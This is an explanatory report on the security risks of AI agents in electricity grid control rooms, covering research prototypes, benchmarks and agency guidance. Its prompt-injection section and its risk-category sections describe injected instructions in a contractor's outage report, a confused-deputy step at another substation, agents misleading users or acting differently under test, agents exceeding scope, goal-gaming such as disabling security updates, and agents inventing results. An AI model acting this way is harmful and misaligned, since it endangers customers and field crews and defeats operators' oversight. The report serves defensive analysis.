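# Security Risks of AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure: Energy Systems

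## What an AI agent is and how it differs from the models grids already use

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal by calling software tools and reading the results. Power companies have used other kinds of AI for many years, mostly to forecast demand, schedule generators and spot failing equipment. Each of those models has one fixed task and returns one kind of output. Researchers now propose using agents in grid control rooms, where an agent might analyse the state of the grid, prepare or carry out operating decisions, and help defend the computer networks the grid depends on.

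The flexibility that makes agents attractive also creates security risks that conventional models lack. An agent reads text from many places, holds accounts on other systems and can take steps that nobody specified beforehand. It is still an open question whether anyone can validate such a system by showing, before deployment, that it will stay within safe limits.

### How operators run a grid

Grid operators have to keep three quantities within limits at once: frequency, voltage and the flow on each line. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Voltage has to stay near its rated value at every substation, because insulation in motors and transformers degrades quickly above about 110% of that value. The flow on each line has to stay below the line's thermal rating, because a hot wire sags and causes a short circuit if it touches a tree. Tree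 contact on three lines set off the North American blackout of August 2003 (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*). Power divides among the lines according to physical laws, so an operator cannot directly reduce the flow on one line. The operator has to change something else, such as a switch or a generator's output, after using a calculation called a power flow to predict where the power will go.

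SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers measurements from the field and sends commands to equipment. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator collects thousands of readings every few seconds. Some are wrong, and some places have no meter. A state estimator therefore compares the readings with a model of the network, looks for errors, and calculates the most likely voltages and flows everywhere. ABB Review's *Under surveillance* (2008) explains that this includes points without telemetry. Nearly every later calculation starts from the result, which is called the state estimate.

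One of those calculations is contingency analysis. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, solves the power flow again, checks for violated limits, and repeats this for every item on a list, which can exceed 9,000 in the western United States. North American reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five minutes. If losing a component would overload another, operators act before the loss happens. They try free measures like switching first, then pay to shift output between generators, and cut off customers only in an emergency. They test the plan against other possible losses and submit it for approval to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the whole region.

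People take most grid control actions, talking by phone to field crews and other control centres. The automatic exceptions include protective relays, which disconnect equipment in danger, and automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants' output.

### Operational technology and its layers

SCADA is a type of operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). Many OT systems are poorly equipped for hostile networks because they were built for safety and reliability rather than cyber security, according to ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, and utilities keep connecting more of them.

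The usual remedy is to separate operational technology (OT) from business networks. The Purdue model, a common way to layer these networks, puts sensors and breakers at level 0, local controllers at level 1, SCADA and operators' screens at level 2, site-wide systems such as data archives at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. NIST recommends a buffer network between the business networks and OT, so that no traffic passes directly from the first to the second, and separate accounts for each.

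The American cyber security agency CISA and ASD's ACSC sort today's AI by the same levels in guidance written with seven other agencies. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from OT. An agent that reads only these exports stays on the office side of the barrier. An agent with a tool that reaches the SCADA system crosses the barrier and brings with it any text it has read on the office side.

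### The agent loop

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop common to most agents. The agent observes its surroundings through inputs such as sensor data or the result of its last action. It reasons about what to do next, often by writing out a plan. It then acts, usually through a tool call, which is a structured request to another program to run a calculation or issue a command. Finally, it updates its memory and repeats the loop until a stopping condition ends the task.

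The language model only produces text. Software around it recognises a tool call in that text, runs the requested program, and adds the result to the model's next input.

### One overloaded line, three systems

Anderson and colleagues describe a synthetic grid with three parallel lines between Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. An experienced operator quickly calculates that if either line trips, the other must carry both loads, 140% of its limit, and will trip as well. The contingency analysis gives 134.8%. If both lines carry exactly 70%, this means the remaining line would take on about 93% of the lost line's flow and the rest would flow through other routes.

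Now suppose it is a hot afternoon. Air conditioning raises demand, power plants lose efficiency, and the lines' ratings drop because hot wire sags further. The overload still exists only in the calculation, but the margin is shrinking.

A forecasting model uses temperature, time of day and past demand to predict demand for each coming hour. It might predict a peak at five o'clock. Its calculation does not include Line 3, so an operator has to connect the forecast to the overload.

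An optimiser comes closer to the problem. In its basic form it looks for the generator outputs $P_i$ that minimise total cost,

$$\min \sum_i c_i(P_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i = D, \qquad |F_\ell| \le F_\ell^{\max} \ \text{for every line } \ell,$$

where $D$ is demand and $F_\ell$ the flow on line $\ell$. Engineers can add the same line limits for the grid as it would look after each possible loss. The optimiser returns a schedule that relieves lines 1 and 2, or reports that no schedule satisfies the constraints. It cannot propose bringing line 3 back early unless somebody made that a variable.

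An agent would start from a typed request to clear the overload before the evening peak. It might fetch the state estimate, rerun the contingency analysis, and find in the outage log that the crew working on line 3 expects to finish at six. That is an hour too late, so it calls the forecasting model for the load at five and the optimiser for a new schedule. But the new schedule would overload another line if a different component failed. The agent instead tests a switching step on a network twin (a computer model of the grid), looks up the operating procedure, and drafts the message to the reliability coordinator.

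Here the agent uses the two conventional models as tools, and Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that agents should always work this way. A language model that produces the numbers itself can write a plausible schedule that violates the physics of the network, and present it as confidently as a correct one. They want a trusted solver to compute every number and a separate check to approve it, while the model plans and explains. Research prototypes such as GridMind and Grid-Agent already couple language models to solvers or validation steps. This approach addresses wrong arithmetic, but it does less about an agent that gives the solver the wrong problem or takes instructions from the wrong person.

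### What changes with an agent

The optimiser's output is always a list of generator settings, so a tester can run thousands of cases and check each list against the limits. An agent has too many possible outputs to list. With ten tools and eight steps, it can call the tools in 100 million different sequences, before counting the values it passes to each. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish agents from traditional automation by this ability to create new action sequences, which is also the main reason methods for testing the older models do not carry over to agents.

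Agents also give attackers a new way in, because they read text. The forecasting model and the optimiser take numbers. Someone who falsifies those numbers can mislead them, and can mislead an agent too, but the forecasting model will still only forecast. The text an agent reads, such as the outage log in the example (perhaps written by a contractor), vendor manuals and emails from neighbouring utilities, can change what the agent is trying to do.

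An agent also needs broader access than a demand forecasting model, which needs little more than past data. The agent above needs the outage log and the procedures, which may sit on the office network, and the state estimate, which comes from OT. If it is to carry out the switching step, it also needs permission to send commands. One program would then hold credentials for both networks, although NIST recommends that people use separate credentials for each. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of OT, so that the AI system has no standing access to it, and logging the system's actions under an identity separate from any person's. Pushing data out works for an agent that only analyses data, but not for one that operates a breaker, because that agent must send commands into OT.

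An agent's memory can carry errors into later plans. If the agent notes at two o'clock that line 3 will return to service at six, and the crew runs into difficulties at four, the agent can keep planning around the outdated note. A false note planted by an attacker can affect its plans in the same way.

An agent's output can vary between runs because engineers usually build randomness into how language models generate text. Engineers can reduce that randomness, but a differently worded alarm may still lead to a different plan. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an optimiser, and testers have to repeat each case and report how often the agent fails. Control room operators may find even a low failure rate hard to accept. Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology and unwilling to use tools that are not extremely consistent.

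Finally, errors build up over the steps of a task. If each step were right 99% of the time and mistakes were independent, a twenty-step task would be free of errors about 82% of the time. Real agents could do better, since they see the results of their tools and can correct themselves. They could also do worse, since one misread measurement affects every later step and some actions on a grid are hard to reverse.

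Some of this also applies to learned controllers built without a language model. Engineers usually train these by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in simulation which action to take in each condition. HADREC, from the US national laboratory PNNL, is one such controller for grid emergencies. Like an agent, a controller of this kind needs authority to send commands and acts repeatedly on a grid that its own actions have changed, so its errors can build up. Some designs also carry an internal memory from step to step. But the controller normally chooses from a fixed menu of actions, takes in measurements rather than prose, uses one narrow interface, and can run so that the same input always gives the same output. An agent takes open-ended sequences of actions, reads text and uses a wide range of accounts.

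### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it, without ever touching the employer's computers. In the hot afternoon example, the equivalent would be a sentence in the contractor's report on line 3, addressed to whatever system reads it. The attacker needs a document that the agent will open, and can do serious harm only if the agent also has a tool that is dangerous when misused.

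The weakness follows from how language models work. A model assigns a probability to a text $w_1,\ldots,w_T$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

Everything the agent reads goes into $w_{<t}$, including the utility's standing rules, the operator's request, the outage log, and the solver's results. The formula doesn't record who wrote which part. Databases once had a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. Developers can mark untrusted text with labels and warnings, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that these markings are not a hard security boundary.

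Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove the point. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted text. With equal odds beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

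where TV measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input, overlap is certain, because the word "open" has the same representation in an operator's command and in a contractor's report. Deeper inside, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem also concerns perfect prevention only. A defence that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails every second time both fall short of it, and a utility would care a good deal which one it had bought.

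Some evidence suggests that a different architecture would help models resist prompt injection. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained to receive system instructions and user input in separate streams. Without any special security training, they resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. These were benchmark tests, and they don't show how well a large model with this design would resist an attacker who studies it.

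A filter can't rely on a list of banned phrases, because a working attack can be rephrased in far too many ways. *SoK* (2026), a study of the range of possible injections, counts about $10^{250}$ strings of 50 tokens for a vocabulary of 100,000, though most are gibberish and would do nothing. *SoK* also reports broad agreement among specialists that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

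Containment means limiting what a deceived agent can do. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He favours fixed safeguards outside the model, such as an action gate (a program that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead). He also cites the rule that while an agent processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule has a drawback in the Seattle–Renton case, because the agent learns from the contractor's report when line 3 will return, but should lose the right to switch lines once it opens that report.

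### Three levels of authority

The damage a deceived or mistaken agent can do depends on its authority. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. It reads data, runs studies and recommends a schedule, and an operator who agrees carries out the schedule through the existing systems. The agent cannot send commands, but bad advice can still do harm, particularly when the operator is near the end of a long shift.

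At the next level, the agent prepares switching commands, which go out only when the operator approves them. How much protection this gives depends on how well the operator understands the situation. If the screen shows the agent's own summary of the contingency analysis, the operator is checking the plan against the agent's account of the facts. If the operator accepts every plan without reading it, the agent is in effect acting alone. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that people who rely on AI lose manual skills and awareness of the system around them.

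An agent that acts alone sends commands without a person approving each one. The two agencies urge operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

A utility can set the level separately for each tool. The same agent might run power flow calculations without approval, need approval to change a generator's output, and have no access to breakers.

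Speed, the usual argument for autonomy, is a weak one for an event like this. Relays already handle the cases that need a response in a fraction of a second, and an agent that has to read, plan and call several tools is poorly suited to replace them. The violations that operators handle themselves develop more slowly. Even the severe ones in Anderson and colleagues' account allow 15 to 30 minutes, which is enough time for a person to read an agent's plan and reject it.

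## Agents for grid analysis and control-room support

Most agents that researchers have built for power grids look up measurements, run power flow and contingency studies, and explain the results to an engineer. Such an agent could save time, because operators now have to work through several screens to answer one question. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) counted five to eight interactions with a control-room dashboard to get a result that their assistant returns after one typed request.

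### An assistant for the Greek transmission grid

The assistant answers questions such as how high demand rose on a given day or which limits the grid would violate after a line outage. It works on a network twin of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect), 46 lines and 20 loads. The open-source program pandapower calculates the power flows.

The language model never contacts the network twin directly. It can only request one tool or give a final answer. A control layer of ordinary code acts as an action gate and checks that the tool is on a fixed list of nine. It then checks the arguments, so an impossible date fails before any calculation starts. If the tool has side effects, the layer stops and waits for an operator. Otherwise it runs the tool and returns a summary to the model, which can then request another tool or answer. After five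 steps, the layer forces an answer.

Five of the nine tools retrieve measurements, notifications or the layout of the network. Two simulate the grid, one at a chosen hour and the other after a line outage, and two start forecasts. The operator has to approve the outage simulation and both forecasts by clicking on a prompt. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments, works once, and expires after five minutes by default. All three tools that need approval run calculations, and none of the nine opens a breaker or changes a generator's output.

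The layer also controls the numbers in each answer. The model receives results as labelled facts (F1, F2 and so on) and may cite a number only by its label. The layer then fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the tool's result instead.

### How the assistant performed

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including routine questions, faulty data and attacks, and ran each one five times with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model run on their own hardware. The assistant completed the task in 93.7% of the 590 runs. Four rules held in every run: only listed tools ran, no run exceeded its step budget, no gated tool ran without approval, and every number came from a tool's output or the validated request. In a further study with four models, the rules held in all 1,416 runs, and task success ranged from 89.8% to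 94.1%. Making the model's output more random led to more wrong tool choices but no rule violations.

A clean record still leaves room for rare failures. If the layer keeps its rules with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $p^n$. The lowest $p$ consistent with the record at 95% confidence is therefore

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,416 runs this gives 99.79%, so the record is still consistent with one failure in about 470 runs. That figure also depends on the runs being independent, but they were repeats of 118 tasks with only 87 distinct request texts. A better reason for confidence is that ordinary code enforces the rules, and engineers can inspect and test that code in the usual ways.

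Mylonas and colleagues also removed each half of the system in turn. One version kept the model without the control layer, and another kept the layer but replaced the model with a program that matches requests to tools by fixed rules.

| Measure | Full assistant | Model without control layer | Control layer with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved gated action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
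| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Routine tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

The 45 unapproved actions are unsurprising, since this version had no approval gate. The unsupported numbers are more informative, although this version also lacked the labels and summaries that help the model handle data. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the summaries and the final check on numbers, unsupported numbers reached the user in 9 of 132 runs.

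All 42 of the fixed-rule program's failures on routine tasks came from two questions about wind power, which it confused with solar, and from twelve multi-step tasks that it could not handle because it calls only one tool. Those twelve tasks all use the same sequence of two tools, so a programmer who added that sequence could close most of the gap with the language model on this benchmark. The language model should be more useful when operators ask questions that nobody anticipated, but the benchmark's templated requests hardly measure that.

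Mistral-Nemo requested unlisted tools 15 times under attack, and the control layer blocked every request. But only one of the 14 attack tasks planted an instruction in text that a tool returned, which is how an attacker would reach a grid agent through a contractor's report. The tests also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the control layer.

Finally, a number can come from the right tool and still be a poor estimate for the real grid. The network twin divides the measured national load equally among its load points, so a point serving a large city draws as much as one serving a small town. It also divides each type of generation equally among the eligible plants. Line flows calculated this way are a weak guide to which real lines are close to their limits.

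### GridMind, Grid-Agent and other prototypes

Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that also runs its calculations in pandapower. One of its agents finds the cheapest generator schedule within the grid's limits, and another runs contingency analysis and ranks the outages. Users can change a load in conversation and ask for a new solution. GridMind can therefore alter the computer model, but it has no link to equipment. It solved the scheduling problem on a standard 118-bus test network every time with each of six language models.

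Its contingency results are less reassuring. When Jin and colleagues asked for the five most critical lines, five of the six models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed line 9 in place of line 6 and gave a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the models' architecture and training, but a solver should return the same result for the same calculation, whichever model runs it. If losing line 9 causes a 165% overload, the other five models missed the worst outage. If it doesn't, GPT-5 Mini's figure is wrong, the others misreported the overload for a line they all listed, or the models studied different grid conditions. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to check against, although the network has only 186 lines and transformers and a conventional program could have tested each one.

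*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) went further towards control. When a line is overloaded or a voltage is out of range, a planning agent proposes switching operations, battery actions or cuts to customers' load. Another agent carries out the plan on a copy of the network, using a power flow solver, and a validation agent reverses it if the grid is no better off. No person approves the steps. On test networks of up to 69 buses, four language models resolved the problems in every scenario, while the two smallest did so in 63% and 44% of scenarios. The fastest model needed less than six seconds on average.

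These success rates don't show how good the plans were. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with conventional optimal power flow solvers to future work. One permitted action is placing a battery at a chosen bus, which is much easier in a simulation than on a real grid. Reversing a plan is also easier in a simulation, because on a real grid customers would already have lost power.

Rojas and colleagues' GridDebugAgent scored lower on a related task, repairing 17 of 39 contingency cases and cutting total violations by 52.3%. The two studies used different tests, so the gap may reflect differences in case difficulty more than in agent quality.

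X-GridAgent and PowerChain automate longer studies with engineering tools. As Mylonas and colleagues describe them, X-GridAgent divides the work into planning, coordination and execution, and runs on a synthetic model of the Texas grid, while PowerChain builds workflows of tool calls for local distribution grids and corrects them using feedback from a verifier. Mylonas and colleagues found no requirement for human approval in the publications on X-GridAgent, PowerChain or GridMind, but they caution that the systems may have safeguards that the publications omit. Another distribution-grid system, *Grid-Orch* (2026), gives the language model 36 tools and leaves all numerical work to the simulator OpenDSS.

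### PowerAgentBench

Each of these teams chose its own tests, which makes their success rates hard to compare. PowerAgentBench offers a shared set of tasks. In its steady-state part, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, ask an agent to find the most dangerous double outages on a 39-bus network. The network has 46 branches, which make $\binom{46}{2} = 1{,}035$ possible pairs. The agent may calculate the exact effect of only 80 pairs, and then submits the 20 it ranks as worst. A hidden program has solved all 1,035 and knows the true worst 20. The main score is

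$$R = \frac{|\,\text{submitted} \cap \text{checked} \cap \text{true worst 20}\,|}{20},$$

so an agent gets no credit for an outage that it guessed without checking.

| Method | Average share of the worst 20 found |
|---|---|
| Script that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% |

The winning script uses a simple ranking that every agent also had as a tool. GPT-5.5 could probably have matched the script by checking the top 80 pairs on that ranking. GPT-5.5's results varied widely across the eight versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, although the worst outage it found was on average 96% as severe as the true worst. Command-R found more dangerous outages than its score reflects, but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. None of the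 language models tried adjusting generators to reduce the overloads, although they could have.

Mistral-Nemo, which came last here, also produced the Greek assistant's 93.7% score. The assistant's tasks mostly require choosing the right tool and filling in the arguments. The outage search requires planning how to use a limited number of calculations, and Mistral-Nemo used only about a third of them. A high score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of ability on the other. The outage search is also a simplified test that ignores voltage limits.

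*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, the agent repairs a faulty computer model of a solar plant by adjusting four controller settings in at most five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. In the other task, the agent ranks ten short circuits, simulates the three most dangerous and tests possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten runs, while Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine each. Haiku completed seven, and a small Qwen model completed none.

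These scores are much better, but the tasks gave the agents less to decide. The prompt for the short-circuit task laid out the procedure in seven steps. Ten successes in ten runs are also weak evidence of reliability, because by the formula above they are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. Some of the agents' estimates also made a fault look less severe than it was. For one fault, all five models that completed the task estimated the lowest voltage at 0.68 to 0.72 of its rated value, when the correct figure was 0.655.

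*PowerBench* (2026) points to a similar weakness in planning and reasoning. Frontier models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when the analysis involved several devices. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

### From prototype to live use

GridMind, Grid-Agent and the Greek assistant are research prototypes tested only on computer models of grids. The Greek assistant is the closest to control-room use because it uses measurements from a real grid, but no operators took part in its evaluation.

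Commercial systems are appearing for planning work, where mistakes are less urgent. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes a system for assessing applications to connect new generation and demand to the grid. Huang and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than every other system they compared on 519 tasks, but they were evaluating their own company's product. Engineers still make the decisions.

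In 2025, California's grid operator was preparing to pilot a generative AI tool for outage reports. The tool could save engineers time by reading the reports for them, and it would not need authority to send commands.

*Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a different system from GridMind, lists what a utility would need before using its agent for connection studies. Sensitive grid models must stay inside the utility's own infrastructure, regulators must accept AI-assisted decisions, and engineers must connect the agent to existing control systems and monitor its health. The privacy requirement may reduce the agent's performance because it favours AI models that a utility can run on its own computers. In the outage search, all three locally run models scored far below GPT-5.5, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

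### How far human approval protects the grid

The Greek experiment shows that software can stop an agent from acting without approval. It doesn't show that a person would refuse a bad request, because the test program gave the approvals in place of an operator. In 3 of 60 runs, the agent was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of one. The benchmark still counted the approval rule as kept, because the gate checks only whether somebody approved the proposal, not whether it matches the original request. An operator who approved the proposal without checking it would get accurate results for the wrong event, and a grid that survives the loss of one line may not survive the loss of two.

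Approval also doesn't catch errors the assistant makes with tools that only read data or run studies that don't require approval. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the assistant made this kind of mistake, such as fetching the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast or simulating the hour before or after the one requested. The control layer let the numbers through because they were genuine. In the Seattle–Renton example, an operator who asked for the 5 p.m. load and got the 4 p.m. figure might conclude that the overload was not coming.

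Each answer from the Greek assistant shows the variable, the time, the tool and its arguments, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake. But the operator would see about 27 correct choices for every wrong one, and people who find a tool reliable may stop checking it, which is known as automation bias. Mylonas and colleagues plan to measure this in a simulated control room, where the same operators will work with and without the assistant. They will record how often operators err and whether they notice when data comes from the wrong source. Until they have results, nobody knows how much protection the approval step gives in practice.

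A sample conversation with GridMind shows why a warning alone may not be enough. The agent reported a total load of 4,242 MW and total generation of 3,868 MW. In a solved grid, generation and imports have to cover the load and the losses, so these totals cannot both be right. The agent rated the solution's convergence "Good", flagged the gap as notable and suggested that the user check the scaling. The generation total may instead omit one generator, since the reply counts 53 and Jin and colleagues list 54 for the same network. An operator would have to work that out alone, and decide in the meantime whether to trust the rest of the answer.

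To catch errors like these, an operator needs to see the original request beside the exact arguments the agent used. The operator also needs a figure that did not come through the agent, such as one from the existing SCADA display, and time to compare them. Severe violations can leave an operator 15 to 30 minutes to respond. The Greek assistant answers in about two seconds, leaving nearly all of that time for checking. In the short-circuit task, the models' median completion times ranged from just under 6 minutes to almost 12. The slowest model would leave about three minutes of a 15-minute window, too little to repeat the study by hand.

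Rerunning the study independently is the most dependable check, but it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Some quicker checks need no expert judgement, such as confirming that generation covers the load and that the hour in the answer matches the hour in the question. Software can run these checks every time, even at the end of a long shift, and leave the operator to judge whether the agent studied the right problem.

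## The security agencies' five categories of risk, applied to a grid operator

The US Energy Department's 2024 report *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* sorted the risks of AI in the energy sector into four categories: accidental failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. This scheme suits conventional models. For example, a demand forecast that goes wrong in an unusually cold week is an accidental failure, while one that goes wrong because someone falsified the temperature readings is the result of an attack.

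Agents add risks that come from their permissions and from the way their parts work together. An agent with no defect in its model can still harm the grid, because it can operate equipment that a contractor can't and it acts on the contractor's words. Several agents can mislead each other, and afterwards nobody may be able to tell which one caused the mistake. In spring 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom sorted these risks into five categories in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. All five concern an organisation's own agents, so they leave out attackers' use of AI, which the Energy Department included.

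The guidance rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. Its examples are invented cases from purchasing, customer support and software maintenance, and the agencies give no figures for how often agents fail. They wrote it for office IT and refer readers with OT to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), earlier guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A utility that lets an agent prepare switching orders goes beyond that advice, but the five categories still help show how such an agent could fail.

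### An agent that prepares switching orders

A switching order is a written list of steps for taking equipment out of service and putting it back. To take a line out, staff open the breakers at both ends, then open the disconnectors, which make a visible gap but can't interrupt a heavy current. They test that the line is dead and connect it to earth before the crew starts work. The sequence matters because opening a disconnector under load draws an arc that can destroy the disconnector and burn anyone nearby. Closing a breaker onto an earthed line causes a short circuit, and energising a line while people are working on it can kill them.

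Suppose a utility's agent reads a contractor's outage request, looks up the network diagram and the state estimate, runs a power flow study and writes the switching order. After an operator approves the order, the agent sends commands to the remotely controlled breakers through SCADA, and a field crew carries out the remaining steps by hand.

### Privilege

The agencies define privilege compromise as an agent gaining more access than its job requires. Engineers might give the switching agent control of every breaker in the region because they can't predict which lines it will work on. A contractor can file outage requests but can't operate equipment. If a request from the contractor, or from someone using a stolen login, leads the agent to add a step at another substation, that person has in effect used the agent's control of a breaker there. Security engineers call such an agent a confused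 deputy.

If that breaker supplies a town, the town loses power. The operator should catch the extra step when approving the order, but one line among thirty is easy to miss. The logs would show a trusted agent carrying out an approved order, which delays detection. An attacker who steals the agent's key has an easier route, because they can send commands without going through the agent or its safeguards.

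The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, the fewest permissions its task needs, and credentials that expire when the job ends. The switching agent could receive a credential that works only for the breakers in the approved request and only between nine and eleven o'clock. A step at another substation would then fail even if the operator had approved it by mistake.

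Narrow permissions do less to protect the crew on the line itself, because the agent needs to close those breakers at the end of the job and could use the same credential to close them too early. The utility could require a separate credential for re-energising the line, and release it only when the crew reports that everyone is clear.

### Design and configuration

An agent with the right permissions on paper can still misuse them because of how engineers connected it to other systems. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, unreviewed outside components, poor separation between agents, and outdated lists of permitted actions.

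The main problem for a switching agent is that a permission check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Control room operators tag a breaker in SCADA to block commands to it while someone is working on the equipment. Suppose the agent checks at eight o'clock that it may close a certain breaker and stores the answer. At half past nine, a crew starts an urgent repair and an operator tags the breaker. If the agent reaches the SCADA system through an interface that doesn't enforce tags, it can rely on the stored answer and close the breaker at ten. This would make the line live, or cause a short circuit beside the crew if they have already earthed it.

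The agencies recommend checking every request at one central decision point when the agent makes it. Here the decision point would read the current tags and refuse the command if it couldn't read them. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when the situation is uncertain, and utilities to keep a register of approved outside components. These are ordinary engineering measures, and testers can check them by tagging a breaker in a test system and confirming that the command fails. A utility can therefore come closer to proving that its protections work in this category than in the other four.

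### Behaviour

Behavioural risks concern what an agent chooses to do with access it legitimately has. In the agencies' example of a badly specified goal, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

A utility might tell its switching agent to minimize customer interruptions. While one line is out for maintenance, the agent could transfer its customers to a neighbouring line and move that line's backup supply elsewhere. Nobody loses power during the switching, so the plan meets the agent's goal. But both lines' customers now depend on one line with no backup, and a single fault would cut them all off. The agent could detect this by running a contingency analysis after the switching as well as before it.

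Attackers can also change an agent's behaviour through prompt injection. The agencies warn that an agent may mislead its users or act differently when it appears to be under test. The agencies cite no measurements for these claims, but researchers have measured manipulation of agents in a simulated nuclear control room, and agents exceeded their permitted scope in real incidents in 2026.

The safeguards include explicit rules about what the agent must never do, limits it can't override, tests by people who try to make it misbehave, and human approval for actions with serious effects. The utility's engineers have to decide which actions need approval, and the agencies warn against leaving that decision to the agent. The agencies suggest ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Engineers need to judge reversibility carefully on a grid, because an operator can reclose a breaker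 in seconds but can't undo an injury or a hospital's loss of power.

A written rule protects only against hazards that someone anticipated. "Never leave more than 5,000 customers without a backup supply" would stop the plan above, but an agent can still combine steps in a dangerous way that satisfies every rule. The agencies concede that the results of current evaluation methods vary with small changes in wording, and that the methods only partly cover real conditions. They say this makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", which explains why they prefer to restrict where organisations use agents.

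### Structure

Developers often split an agent's work among several smaller agents. For switching orders, one might collect the documents and measurements, another write the steps, and a third check them. The agencies describe how a small coordination fault can make such agents hand tasks back and forth until they exhaust the computing resources. Some then invent results, which the others accept as true.

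A storm would create these conditions. Dozens of lines trip within an hour, outage requests pile up, and the data-collecting agent stops receiving data from an overloaded archive. It reports that a breaker is open because that breaker is open in most of the orders it has seen. The planning agent then writes a step to open the disconnector beside it, and the checking agent approves the order because it works from the same report. If the breaker is actually closed and the line is carrying current, the disconnector will arc when it opens.

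To contain such failures, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents with different functions, limiting how much computing each can use, and confirming critical facts from several sources. They also suggest having redundant agents check each other, but this is a weaker safeguard if the agents read the same archive. A direct reading of the breaker's position from the substation would be better evidence than a second agent's assessment. It costs little, and the order could require it immediately before any disconnector opens.

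### Accountability

After the disconnector fails, investigators need to find out whether the outage request was wrong, the archive out of date, the plan faulty, or the operator careless. The agencies warn that agents divide decisions among components with separate logs, and that the same request can produce different actions on different runs. Investigators may therefore replay the storm and get a correct order. Meanwhile, the utility must either withdraw the agent from all work or leave in place a fault that could damage the next disconnector.

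The remedy is a single record of every message, tool call and result, kept where the agent can't change it. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs, and policies that name who is legally responsible and who owns the risk. For the switching agent, the record should include the exact model version, the network diagram it read, the measurements it received and the screen the operator approved. Long chains of reasoning make these logs large and repetitive, so useful evidence can still be hard to find.

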